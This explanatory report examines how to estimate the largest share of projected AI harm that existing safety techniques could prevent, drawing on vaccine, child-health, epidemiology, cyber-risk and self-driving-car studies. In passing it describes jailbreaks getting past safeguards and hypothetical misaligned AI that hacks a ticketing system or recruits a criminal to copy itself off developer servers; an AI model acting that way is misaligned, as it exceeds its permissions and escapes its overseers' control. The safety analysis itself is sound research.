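# How much AI harm could current safety techniques prevent?

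## What does a ceiling on harm reduction mean?

AI safety techniques are measures that developers and operators take to keep AI systems from causing harm. A company might remove weapons research from its model's training text, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter the model's answers, or check who its customers are. Companies differ widely in how much of this they do. If every developer and operator used every existing technique properly, how much of the harm that people expect from AI would disappear?

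A ceiling on harm reduction is the largest share of projected harm that existing techniques could prevent if everyone adopted them wherever they apply. Nobody has published a single ceiling for AI harm as a whole. The idea is easiest to see in medicine, where such estimates exist.

### A vaccine and its three limits

Some types of human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus, cause cervical cancer. One common vaccine targets two of them, types 16 and 18. *Causal attribution of human papillomavirus genotypes to invasive cervical cancer worldwide* (Wei, Georges and colleagues, 2024) drew on 1,174 studies and traced 77% of cervical cancers to those two types. The other 23% come from types the vaccine does not target, so it would prevent few of them even if it worked perfectly and every girl received it.

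The real vaccine is nearly perfect against the types it targets. NIH's *One dose of HPV vaccine as effective as two* (2026) describes a trial of more than 20,000 girls in Costa Rica, in which the vaccine was at least 97% effective against persistent infection with types 16 and 18. Multiplying 97% by 77% gives a ceiling of about 75% of cervical cancers prevented, provided every girl gets the vaccine in time.

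WHO's *Immunization coverage* reports that 33% of girls received a first dose of the vaccine in 2025, up from 17% in 2019 but far short of the 90% target for 2030. At 33% coverage, the vaccine would prevent roughly a quarter of the cancers, compared with three quarters if every girl received it.

AI safety techniques have the same limits. *Reach* is the share of the harm that passes through a point where a technique can act. *Efficacy* is the share of the harm within reach that the technique prevents when people use it properly. *Adoption* is the share of relevant systems and uses in which the technique is in place. Raising coverage from 33% to 100% would make adoption perfect but leave reach and efficacy unchanged, so a quarter of the cancers would remain. This remainder is the residual harm, and nearly all of it would be due to limited reach.

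Raising the ceiling requires a different vaccine. An existing one covers five more cancer-causing types, which raises the reach to about 95%, and Medical Brief reports that a single dose was 94.5% effective against persistent infection with all seven types. That vaccine's ceiling is about 89%, higher than any campaign to distribute the two-type vaccine could be expected to reach, however well run.

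A ceiling on harm reduction means little without a baseline, the projected harm against which the reduction is measured. The 75% applies to girls who have not yet been exposed to the virus. Cochrane's *What are the benefits and risks of different human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines*, a review of 225 studies, notes that the vaccines do not work well in people already exposed, and that cervical cancer usually takes more than ten years to develop after infection. The same vaccine's ceiling is near zero if the baseline is all cervical cancer diagnosed in the next five years.

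An efficacy figure also depends on which outcome is counted. The Costa Rican trial counted infections, which are only a stand-in for cancers. Cochrane found that cervical cancer was about 80% less common among people vaccinated by age 16, with a plausible range from 56% to 91%, which is consistent with a ceiling of 75%. AI safeguards have not yet been checked against actual harm in this way. Tests typically measure how many bad requests a safeguard catches or how much effort it takes to get around it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) concede that relating such results to overall risk needs more research.

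A single percentage for adoption combines different kinds of gaps. UNICEF's *WUENIC progress and challenges* (2026) counts 43.6 million girls who did not receive the HPV vaccine. About half live in countries that do not offer it, and the rest live in countries that offer it but did not reach them. AI can have both gaps, since one developer may not use a technique at all while another applies it to only some products. The *Equity-oriented toolkit for health technology assessment and knowledge translation* separates coverage, health workers' compliance and patients' adherence. This report uses a simpler scheme in which efficacy assumes proper use, so a filter that a company installs but misconfigures counts as a failure of adoption.

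The benefit of a protective measure is not always proportional to its adoption. Vaccination can also protect people who are not vaccinated. *A Pocket Manual for Human Papillomavirus Vaccines* reports that infections with four vaccine types fell by 74% even among unvaccinated young women in the United States. With deliberate abuse of AI, partial adoption probably brings less than a proportional benefit, because an attacker refused by nine chatbots can use a tenth that agrees to help. Ninety per cent adoption might then deliver much less than ninety per cent of the ceiling.

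### The techniques

Safety techniques can be sorted into groups, called mitigation families, by the point at which they act. The running example here is a person with little training in biology who wants a chatbot's help to make a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out this kind of help.

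The earliest safeguard is filtering the training data, where the developer removes documents on, say, making pathogens more dangerous so that the model never learns that information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three drawbacks: much of the same literature helps a model assist with vaccine development, a model can piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless sources, and a user can paste the missing material into the conversation.

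Training a model's behaviour changes its responses but doesn't remove its knowledge. Developers train the model on examples of good refusals, or they have people rate its answers and train it towards the highly rated ones, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model then declines harmful requests, but a cleverly reworded request may still succeed because the model retains the knowledge needed to answer it.

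Input and output screening uses a separate classifier to score each request and draft answer, and the classifier can block either one. Meta's Llama Guard and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are examples. They are weak against a harmful project that someone splits into innocent-looking questions and spreads over several accounts.

Limiting access means deciding who can use which of a model's abilities. A developer could reserve detailed help with pathogens for verified medical researchers, or release a new model to a small group before opening it to everyone. These techniques also include restrictions on the AI system itself. A sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, keeps an AI agent away from sensitive systems no matter who instructs it.

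Monitoring covers many conversations and continues after release. A company may be able to work out from its logs that scattered questions belong to one project, and it can then suspend the accounts or, in a severe case, call the police. Monitoring reduces users' privacy, because the company has to keep records of what they ask.

Unlike the other techniques, testing before release prevents harm only through what the developer does next, such as adding a classifier or postponing the launch. Staff or outside specialists try to get dangerous help from the model to learn whether it can give that help and whether the safeguards hold. An estimate that includes a separate reduction for testing, on top of the reduction from the safeguards it prompts, counts the same benefit twice.

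These are all model-level techniques, meaning measures that act on a model or the service around it. Other defences act further along the pathway, the chain of events by which an AI system causes harm. For instance, a firm that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders and refuse a would-be weapon maker. Whether "existing techniques" includes such public defences affects the ceiling, so anyone estimating it has to specify whether they are included. The evidence on these defences is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that many measures to build society's resilience to AI are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation.

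Switching the models off would raise the ceiling to 100%, but it would also make them useless. Every family of safety techniques has a milder version of this problem. A stricter classifier stops more weapon makers but also more medical students. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all the biology from the training data would severely degrade the model for legitimate science. A meaningful ceiling therefore assumes that the systems stay about as useful as they are now, and an efficacy figure means little without the strictness setting used to measure it.

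One might hope to determine the ceiling from a list of every available mitigation. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIT and partner institutions, is the largest such list. It extracts 831 mitigations from 13 documents and sorts them into four categories and 23 subcategories. Examples on the catalogue's public page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, range from watermarks on synthetic media to ethics boards and anonymous channels for whistleblowers.

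But the catalogue does not rate any of the 831 entries for effectiveness, and Saeri and colleagues state that it also leaves out cost and interaction effects. Many entries do not name the risk they are meant to reduce, so their reach cannot be determined. The number of times a measure appears also does not show how many companies use it. The catalogue is therefore a good list of what could be done, but it contains none of the quantities needed to estimate a ceiling. The ceiling could be low even with this many entries if most of them act on the same few pathways to harm.

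### Four sources of harm

How much harm safety techniques can prevent depends on where the harm comes from. Shah and colleagues distinguish four sources of harm according to which kinds of remedy could work.

*Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system against its developer's intent. Examples include the weapon maker and a hacker who uses an AI system to attack a power station. *Misalignment* is when an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI system that is asked to buy cinema tickets and hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people already hold.

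*Mistakes* are harms the AI system causes without knowing that it will. For example, an agent in charge of a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knows that it will cause harm, though Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, to include, for instance, a bias that training has instilled in the model. In practice, an investigator may find it hard to tell a mistake from misalignment.

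*Structural harm* arises from how many people, firms and systems interact, with no single system at fault. Suppose a hundred banks each run a well-behaved trading agent, and all hundred agents sell at once because they respond to the same signal. A filter would find no misbehaving agent to block. Shah and colleagues define structural harms as those that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls.

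Model-level techniques might prevent some structural harm. The definition of structural harm refers to changing *one* system, whereas a ceiling assumes that everybody adopts the techniques at once, and changing all hundred trading agents might well prevent the crash. Still, Shah and colleagues expect most structural risks to need bespoke remedies, often new norms or institutions, so they leave them out of their strategy. They also leave out mistakes, because they think ordinary safety engineering should handle the severe ones. Their strategy is for harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole, so everyday errors could still be a large part of everyday harm.

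The four sources also overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers, which would involve both misalignment and misuse. Adding up the reductions calculated for each source counts such cases twice.

### Why the ceiling needs a date, and why it is not a forecast

The two HPV vaccines have different ceilings, so an estimate for one is a poor guide to the other. The same problem affects estimates for "current AI safety techniques", which change faster than vaccines do. The Frontier Model Forum expects developers to produce new mitigations while others become less effective, and Bengio and colleagues describe attackers who keep finding ways past new defences. A ceiling calculated from tests run in 2025 applies to the techniques available then, even if it is published in December 2026.

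Estimates of reach also go out of date. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, and the original developer can't screen requests or suspend accounts when people run it on their own machines. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that such models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A dangerous ability that a company keeps behind classifiers and identity checks today may therefore soon be available without either, in which case the classifiers would cover a smaller share of the harm even if they worked as well as before.

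A cutoff date alone leaves unclear which techniques qualify. Researchers have tried for some time to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge after training, but so far a modest amount of further training can often restore it. It seems reasonable to count a technique as existing if a developer could deploy it now, and to assume it works only as well as it does now. Possible improvements belong in an estimate of what research might add.

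Finally, a ceiling assumes that every developer adopts a technique and runs it well, whereas a forecast depends on estimates of how many will adopt it and how well they will run it. For the two-type HPV vaccine, the ceiling is 75%, but the expected reduction at 2025 coverage is nearer 25%. Expert surveys may differ from both. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has experts judge harms under business as usual and under "pragmatic" mitigation, which need not mean full adoption.

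The ceiling still depends on a forecast, because its baseline is a projection of future harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both a plateau in AI capabilities by 2030 and a dramatic acceleration as plausible, and adds that systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks. Because the ceiling is a percentage of total harm, it stays the same if there turns out to be twice as much harm of every kind. An error in the projected mix of harms matters more. If structural harm grows faster than misuse, the ceiling for model-level techniques would probably fall, even if every safeguard worked as well as it does today.

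## How is a ceiling calculated?

The HPV vaccine's ceiling took a single multiplication because it concerned one vaccine and one disease. AI causes harm along many pathways, and safety techniques reach some of them far better than others. An analyst therefore multiplies once for each pathway and adds up the results:

ceiling = sum over all pathways of (share of baseline harm × reach × efficacy)

Adoption does not appear in the formula because a ceiling assumes that it is complete.

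### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose projected harm comes to 100 units: 40 from misuse, 35 from errors (mistakes and misalignment together) and 25 from structural harm.

| Source of harm | Units of harm | Reach | Efficacy | Units prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 40 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 22.4 |
| Errors | 35 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 14.7 |
| Structural harm | 25 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
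| Total | 100 | | | 38.35 |

Current safety techniques could prevent at most about 38% of AI harm. Of the remaining 62 units in every 100, about 13 get past techniques that were in a position to stop them, and the other 48.5 never pass a point where a technique can act. Perfect efficacy would therefore raise the ceiling only to 51.5%, while perfect reach at current efficacy would raise it to 69%.

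If only half of the relevant systems had the techniques, and the benefit were proportional to adoption, the techniques would prevent about 19% of the harm. The real figure would probably be lower, since attackers can switch to systems without them.

Changing one input at a time gives a sense of which matters most. Raising the reach for misuse from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 3.2 points to the ceiling, and raising efficacy against misuse from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 2.8. The same improvement in efficacy against structural harm adds only a quarter of a point, because so little of that harm is within reach. Small improvements therefore raise the ceiling most when they target misuse. But the reach for structural harm has the most room to improve, and raising it to 1 would add 11 points. If structural harm tripled and everything else stayed the same, the ceiling would fall to 27%.

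### The same calculation in epidemiology

In epidemiology, the preventable fraction is the share of observed cases that would not have occurred if everyone had received a treatment. Gonçalves and Suzuki (2026), in *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions*, prove that the fraction for a whole population is the average of its subgroups' fractions, weighted by each subgroup's share of the cases. The ceiling formula takes the same kind of weighted average, with pathways as the subgroups. Multiplying reach by efficacy gives each pathway's fraction, which in the invented example is 56% for misuse, 42% for errors and 5% for structural harm.

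The weights are easy to get wrong. In a hypothetical trial described by Gonçalves and Suzuki, the highest-risk group makes up half of the participants but two thirds of the cases, so it gets two thirds of the weight. A ceiling likewise has to weight pathways by harm rather than by number of users or conversations, since a few hundred people could cause most of the damage.

A ceiling calculated from observed harm is lower than one calculated from the harm that would occur without safeguards, because existing safeguards have already prevented some of it. In the hypothetical trial, half of the people had already received the treatment, and giving it to the rest would prevent 23% of the cases that occurred. The trial's figures imply that the same treatment would prevent about 37% of cases if nobody had received it beforehand. The same gap arises with AI incidents because some developers already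 use safeguards. In the invented example, 50% adoption would leave about 81 units of harm, and full adoption would then remove another 19, or 24% of what was left, compared with 38% for the same techniques if no developer had already adopted them.

For changes that fall short of full adoption, epidemiologists use the potential impact fraction. *Contribution of Trans-Fatty Acid Intake to Coronary Heart Disease Burden in Australia* defines it as the proportional change in disease after a change in the population's exposure to a risk factor:

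PIF = (∫RR(x)P(x)dx − ∫RR(x)P\*(x)dx) / ∫RR(x)P(x)dx

Here x is the level of exposure, RR(x) is the relative risk at that level, P(x) is the current distribution of exposure across the population, and P\*(x) is the distribution after the change. For AI, x could be how poorly protected a system is. An analyst could then estimate the effect of raising adoption from 50% to 80%.

The analyst still has to choose P\*. *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding*, a study from Nigeria, lists several options used in health research, including the lowest risk theoretically possible, whether or not anyone could achieve it, and a "feasible" minimum that some population has already reached. Under the feasible option, every AI developer would match the most careful one. The estimate of preventable harm would then fall below the ceiling if even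 the most careful developer leaves some techniques unused.

### Why preventable shares can add up to more than 100%

Smoking accounts for 39.1% of deaths from oesophageal cancer worldwide, alcohol for 31.8%, a diet low in fruit for 19.0%, high body mass for 18.6% and chewing tobacco for 7.3%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) notes that these published figures add up to 115.8%. The total can correctly exceed 100% because the same death can count in more than one share. For example, if a cancer developed only because someone both smoked and drank, removing either habit would have prevented it, so the death counts under both smoking and alcohol.

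Many smokers in Taiwan also chew betel quid, a stimulant made with areca nut. Lee and Wu attribute 19.7% of oral cancer deaths among men there to smoking alone, 18.5% to betel quid alone and 27.1% to the two in combination. On those figures, ending smoking would prevent 46.8% of the deaths and ending betel chewing would prevent 45.6%. Ending both would prevent 65.3%, less than the 92.4% that comes from adding the two, because that sum counts the deaths from the combination twice.

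Many AI harms also have several necessary causes. Suppose a fraud requires a cloned voice, a faked caller number and a bank that releases the money without a second check. The AI developer, the phone company and the bank could each prevent 100% of such frauds, so their shares would add up to 300%. If the ceiling for AI techniques is 38%, everyone else might therefore be able to prevent more than the remaining 62%.

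To avoid double counting in the formula, an analyst has to assign each unit of harm to one pathway. When two techniques act on the same pathway, the second should get credit only for harm that the first lets through. The Lives Saved Tool, a computer model for planning child health programmes, works this way. *Estimating the child health equity potential of improved sanitation in Nepal* explains that the tool applies preventive measures first and applies later ones only to the deaths that remain.

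Knowing what causes a harm also doesn't establish how much of it is preventable. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that a preventable share is meaningful only if someone can name an intervention that would achieve it. Exercise and liposuction both reduce obesity, for instance, but would have very different effects on deaths. Similarly, knowing that misuse causes 40% of the harm in the invented example doesn't establish how much of that share a classifier could stop.

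### Estimating the inputs with a risk model

Because there is so little data on AI harm, many of the inputs have to come from expert judgement. Quantitative risk models, long used in the nuclear industry, can organise that judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method for AI, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI, a research organisation, led both projects.

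The first step is to choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gives hundreds of possibilities, and the researchers kept nine that they judged realistic and representative. In one, a criminal gang locks a small firm's files and demands a ransom.

The second step breaks the scenario into parameters. Expected annual damage is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. The gang has to complete several stages, such as getting into the network and spreading to other machines, so the chance of success is the product of each stage's probability given that the previous stage succeeded.

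Next, the researchers estimate every parameter for a world without AI, using case histories, threat intelligence and statistics on past attacks. An outside expert reviews the estimates. To test this review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three.

The fourth and fifth steps account for AI. The researchers pick benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and rank the tasks by difficulty. They then ask experts to estimate each parameter for attackers whose AI system can do a given task and all easier ones, but nothing harder. The ransomware scenario required 50 estimates per expert, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a confidence level for that range. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part. They answered alone, discussed their reasons in a workshop and then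 revised their answers.

Finally, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each parameter from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of possible annual damage.

Murray and colleagues found that the AI systems available in 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Human experts estimated AI's effect only in the small-firm ransomware scenario. For the other eight, a language model simulated five cybersecurity experts. When people and the language model both estimated the ransomware scenario, the resulting increases in total risk could differ more than tenfold. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right.

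Part of the difficulty is that errors in the parameters multiply. In another invented case, 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. Now suppose AI raises these figures to 120 gangs, 25 attempts, 6% and $220,000. No parameter has risen by more than a quarter, but the damage has almost doubled, to $39.6 million. An expert who slightly overestimated all four parameters would therefore greatly overestimate the total.

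### Adding a safeguard to the model

None of the nine cyber models includes AI safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, because even leading AI models remained vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They suggest that a later version could also multiply by the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access.

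The access factor should apply only to the damage AI adds, since gangs can still attack without AI. If safeguards cut access to 30% of its original level in the invented ransomware case, the added damage would fall from $19.6 million to $5.9 million, and total damage from $39.6 million to $25.9 million. The 30% must account for access to every capable system a gang could use, including open-weight models.

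Safeguards can also work by wasting an attacker's time. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, model a novice who tries to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help. Their estimate of annual risk is

risk = a × D × ∫p(t)f(t)dt

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage per success. The function f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to invest, and p(t) is their chance of success after time t.

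The developer first calculates the risk with no assistant, and then with an unprotected one. A red team, a group paid to defeat the safeguards, then measures how much time the safeguards add to getting harmful requests answered. The developer adds this time to the novice's schedule and calculates the risk again. Suppose a novice would have a 10% chance of success after 100 days with the unprotected assistant, and getting round the safeguards takes 60 days. With the safeguards, the novice would need 160 days to reach the same 10% chance.

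The safeguards prevent most of the harm that depended on the assistant if most novices give up before then, but much less if most would persist for a year. Their effectiveness therefore depends on attackers' patience as well as the quality of the filter, and a red team can measure only the filter's quality. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

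Even a good set of such models would leave many of the values in the ceiling formula unknown. The nine cyber scenarios are too narrow to add up to total cyber risk, so they can't supply the shares of baseline harm. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market. An analyst would still have to guess all three inputs for structural harm.

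### Choices that change the answer

In the invented ransomware case, safeguards prevented $13.7 million of damage. That is 35% of all the damage the gangs would have done with unrestricted AI, but 70% of the damage that AI added. A developer deciding whether to release a model would probably want the 70% figure, which is why Clymer and colleagues subtract the risk that exists without the assistant. A government choosing between AI safeguards and better backups for small firms would want the 35% figure. The two figures are the same for harms that could not happen without AI, such as losing control of an AI system.

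A second choice is whether to count incidents equally or weight them by severity. For example, 99 frauds might cost $10,000 each and one attack on a hospital network might cost $10 million. Safeguards that stop 80% of the frauds and have a 20% chance of stopping the attack would prevent, on average, 79% of the incidents but only 25% of the cost.

This gap could be large. Murray and colleagues think damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare catastrophes make up a substantial part of expected harm. They say people find it hard to judge how large or likely such extremes are, and recommend modelling them separately. A ceiling weighted by severity may therefore depend mostly on how well safeguards work against a few events that nobody has observed.

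A ceiling also depends on its time horizon. Epidemiologists distinguish attributable burden, the present disease that different past behaviour would have prevented, from avoidable burden, the future disease that a change now could prevent. A ceiling on projected AI harm is a kind of avoidable burden. *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* describes avoidable burden as arguably more relevant to policy but very difficult to estimate, because it requires scenarios of the future.

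Past exposure can also have lasting effects. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* gives the example of former smokers, who may remain at higher risk than people who never smoked. Similarly, a developer who adds safeguards to an open-weight model today can't add them to the copies people have already downloaded.

Delaying a catastrophe also looks less like preventing it when risk is measured over a long period. Suppose safeguards halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 10% to 5%. Over one year, they halve the chance of at least one catastrophe. Over thirty years, they reduce that chance only from 96% to 79%, a relative reduction of 18%. Lee and Wu prefer yearly rates to cumulative risks partly because smokers and non-smokers all die eventually, so comparing their cumulative risks over a long enough period would attribute no deaths to smoking.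 But if a catastrophe can happen only once, people may care about the cumulative chance instead.

### Three kinds of limit

Some limits on a technique can be proved. Suppose a doctor and a poisoner type the same question about a lethal dose. A classifier that receives only the text can't tell them apart, so it must allow both requests, refuse both or choose at random. A better classifier would have the same limit. Getting past it requires changing the conditions of the proof, for example by checking who is a doctor.

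Other limits come from the current state of engineering. Murray and colleagues treat vulnerability to jailbreaks as one of these, since they expect the access factor to become more important as safeguards improve. In the first invented example, imperfect efficacy accounts for the 13 points between 38% and 51.5%, and better engineering might recover many of them.

The remaining limits come from how "safety technique" is defined. Clymer and colleagues consider only safeguards that a developer applies to an AI service, not measures such as repairing weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Those measures could still enter their equation by lowering the damage per success or the chance of success. Suppose the definition in the first example were widened to include market rules that halt trading in a crash, increasing the reach for structural harm from 0.1 to 0.6. That change in definition alone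 would raise the ceiling from 38% to about 45%.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that written safety arguments for advanced AI concentrate on whether a finished system is safe to deploy and neglect decisions made during its design. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering choices made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the case for their safety. On their view, a list of safety techniques should include changes to a model's training and perhaps a decision not to use a riskier design.

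There is a good case for including these, but a broader definition tends to produce a higher number. Levine gives an extreme example from medicine, where counting "being over 15" as a risk factor for breast cancer would attribute 100% of cases to it. An analyst can guard against this by listing which measures count before estimating what they would prevent.

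## How accurate were ceiling estimates in child health and road safety?

It is too early to compare any ceiling estimate for AI harm with what happened afterwards, but two estimates from other fields are old enough to check. One, from 2003, was of the child deaths that existing health measures could prevent, and the other, from 2020, was of the crashes that self-driving cars could prevent.

### The 63% estimate for child deaths

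About 10.8 million children under five died in 2000, 90% of them in 42 countries. *How many child deaths can we prevent this year?* (Jones, Steketee and colleagues, 2003) estimated how many of these deaths existing measures could have prevented. It covered 23 measures, including measles vaccine, insecticide-treated bednets and oral rehydration therapy, a cheap drink that replaces the water and salts a child loses through diarrhoea. Each measure had at least limited evidence that it reduced deaths, and the researchers judged that low-income countries could deliver it widely.

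For each country, Jones and colleagues combined the number of deaths from each cause, the efficacy of each measure against that cause, and the share of children or mothers who already received it. That share was often low, with oral rehydration therapy reaching about 20% of the children who needed it and treated bednets reaching 2%. They then calculated how many deaths would be prevented if coverage rose to 90% for exclusive breastfeeding and 99% for every other measure.

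Like the Lives Saved Tool, the researchers' model applied each measure only to the deaths that the others had not prevented. For example, if a vaccine prevents 60% of the deaths from a disease and a drug prevents 50%, the vaccine leaves 400 out of 1,000 deaths, and the drug then leaves 200. Starting with the drug gives the same result. Using this method, the researchers estimated that the 23 measures could prevent 6.0 million of the 9.7 million deaths in the 42 countries, or 63%. Adding up the separate estimates would have given roughly all 9.7 million.

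| Cause of death | Deaths in 2000 (millions) | Share preventable |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn disorders | 3.2 | 55% |
| Diarrhoea | 2.1 | 88% |
| Pneumonia | 2.1 | 65% |
| Malaria | 0.9 | 91% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.3 | 48% |
| Measles | 0.1 | 100% |
| Other | 0.9 | 0% |
| All causes | 9.7 | 63% |

Of the 3.6 million deaths that would remain, about 1.4 million had causes, including some newborn disorders, that no measure on the list addressed. The rest had causes that the measures could reduce but not eliminate.

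The total was less sensitive to error than the estimates for individual measures. Counting only the measures with strong evidence lowered it to 57%. When Jones and colleagues assumed that one measure saved fewer lives, other measures prevented more of the same deaths, so the total barely changed. The total could therefore be about right even if a few efficacy figures were wrong, but it would be too high if most of them were too high, for instance because clinics did worse than the original trials.

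Jones and colleagues considered their 63% estimate conservative. They had left out vaccines against rotavirus and pneumococcus, which researchers were still assessing, and emergency obstetric care, which they thought the poorest countries could not provide widely. They also left out longer gaps between births because nobody had worked out which causes of death the gaps affected, although one study had linked them to 19% lower child mortality in India.

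### What happened to child deaths

The United Nations aimed to cut child mortality by two thirds between 1990 and 2015. Jones and colleagues concluded that existing measures were enough to meet this target. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine made a stronger claim in the headline of its press release, *Child deaths target could be achieved easily, but time is running out* (2003).

*The unfinished agenda in child survival* (Bryce, Victora and Black, 2013) reviewed the progress ten years later. Deaths had fallen to 7.6 million in 2010. The number of children had grown, and 11.6 million would have died at 2000 death rates, so the reduction was 4 million deaths, or about a third. This was only a little over half the reduction that the ceiling allowed for. None of the 75 countries with nearly all the world's child deaths had come close to full coverage of even a minimum set of essential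 measures.

So nobody has tested the 63% directly. The fall in deaths doesn't confirm it, because some of the fall may have come from better education for mothers, lower birth rates or better government. Researchers still disagreed in 2013 about how much these factors contributed. Bryce and colleagues thought these factors mattered but wider coverage would usually save lives sooner.

The least accurate part of the 2003 work was probably the judgement that poor countries could deliver the measures widely. Bryce and colleagues concede that the original group may have been too optimistic about how quickly families would use services closer to home. In 2003 the group worried about trained staff waiting in refurbished clinics for sick children to arrive, and by 2013 the worry was about well-stocked community health workers waiting at home for families to seek care. Cost was another obstacle. In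 Mali, even the poorest families still had to pay for oral rehydration salts.

The list of measures also changed. By 2013 a WHO review had identified 52 measures with agreed evidence of a significant effect on newborn and child survival, and the rotavirus and pneumococcal vaccines had become available. The newer long-lasting bednets stopped working sooner than expected, and the rotavirus vaccine was only moderately effective in low-income countries. The additions probably still raised the ceiling, because they could prevent some deaths that the 2003 measures could not.

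So 63% may well have been right as a ceiling, even though it would have been a poor forecast for 2010.

### Can self-driving cars prevent a third of crashes, or 72%?

Driver error is the final failure in the chain of events behind 94% of American crashes. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) examined whether self-driving cars would therefore prevent nearly all of these crashes. They wrote their paper, *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation.

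They used a federal survey of crashes serious enough for someone to call an ambulance and tow away at least one vehicle. Mueller (2022), in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, gives the sample as 5,471 crashes from 2005 to 2007. The researchers read the case files and sorted the drivers' contributions into five categories:

- sensing and perceiving, such as failing to notice a hazard in time
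- predicting, such as misjudging what another driver will do
- planning and deciding, such as speeding or following too closely
- execution, such as swerving the wrong way
- incapacitation, such as being drunk or asleep

They then imagined that every vehicle was self-driving, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions. These vehicles would avoid all crashes that involved an incapacitated driver or in which perception errors were the only driver-related factor. AASHTO Journal's *Study*, a news report on the first release, gives 24% for perception errors alone and 10% for incapacitation, a total of 34%. The academic journal version gives 23% for perception errors, which makes the total 33%.

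The other two thirds might remain if the cars drove like people. Speeding was a factor in 23% of crashes and illegal manoeuvres in 15%. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) gives the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had difficulty identifying the woman at the roadside, and once it had, it failed to predict that she would cross and did not take the right evasive action.

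Counting only pure perception errors may lower the estimate. Suppose a speeding driver looks at a phone and hits a stopped car. An attentive driver might have braked in time even at that speed, but the study would still put this crash among those that could remain. Assuming perfect sensors, however, raises the estimate.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of companies, non-profits and universities, objected on the day IIHS announced the results. PAVE (2020) accepted the crash data but pointed out that developers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws. It added the 38% of crashes that involved those behaviours to the original 34% and arrived at 72%.

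IIHS had warned that passengers might want to go faster than was safe. PAVE replied that its members would not let passengers override safety. Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent* quotes PAVE's complaint that assuming the vehicles would respond unsafely was like saying "a marble won't roll very far if it's not round".

The 72% could be too high because it counts every crash in which speeding or an illegal manoeuvre played a part as preventable by obeying the law, although a law-abiding car could still misjudge a gap in traffic. It could also be too low because it leaves out crashes that self-driving cars might prevent by avoiding other execution errors, where PAVE expected them to have a large advantage.

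IIHS and PAVE used the same crashes and both assumed full adoption, but they made different assumptions about how the cars would drive. IIHS's one-third figure was for a car that sees better than a person and never gets drunk but otherwise makes human decisions. PAVE added a rule that the car must obey the law. IIHS agreed that cars designed to put safety before speed and convenience could prevent more crashes. Its one-third figure therefore depended on how the cars were designed to drive, a condition that Land Line's headline left out.

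The same disagreement could arise over AI agents. A developer could make an agent ask for permission before every payment, even if many customers would find this annoying. An analyst who assumes developers will give customers what they want would leave this rule out and estimate a lower ceiling than one who includes it.

### What Waymo's crash record adds

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, reports that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for comparable human drivers. The comparison covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

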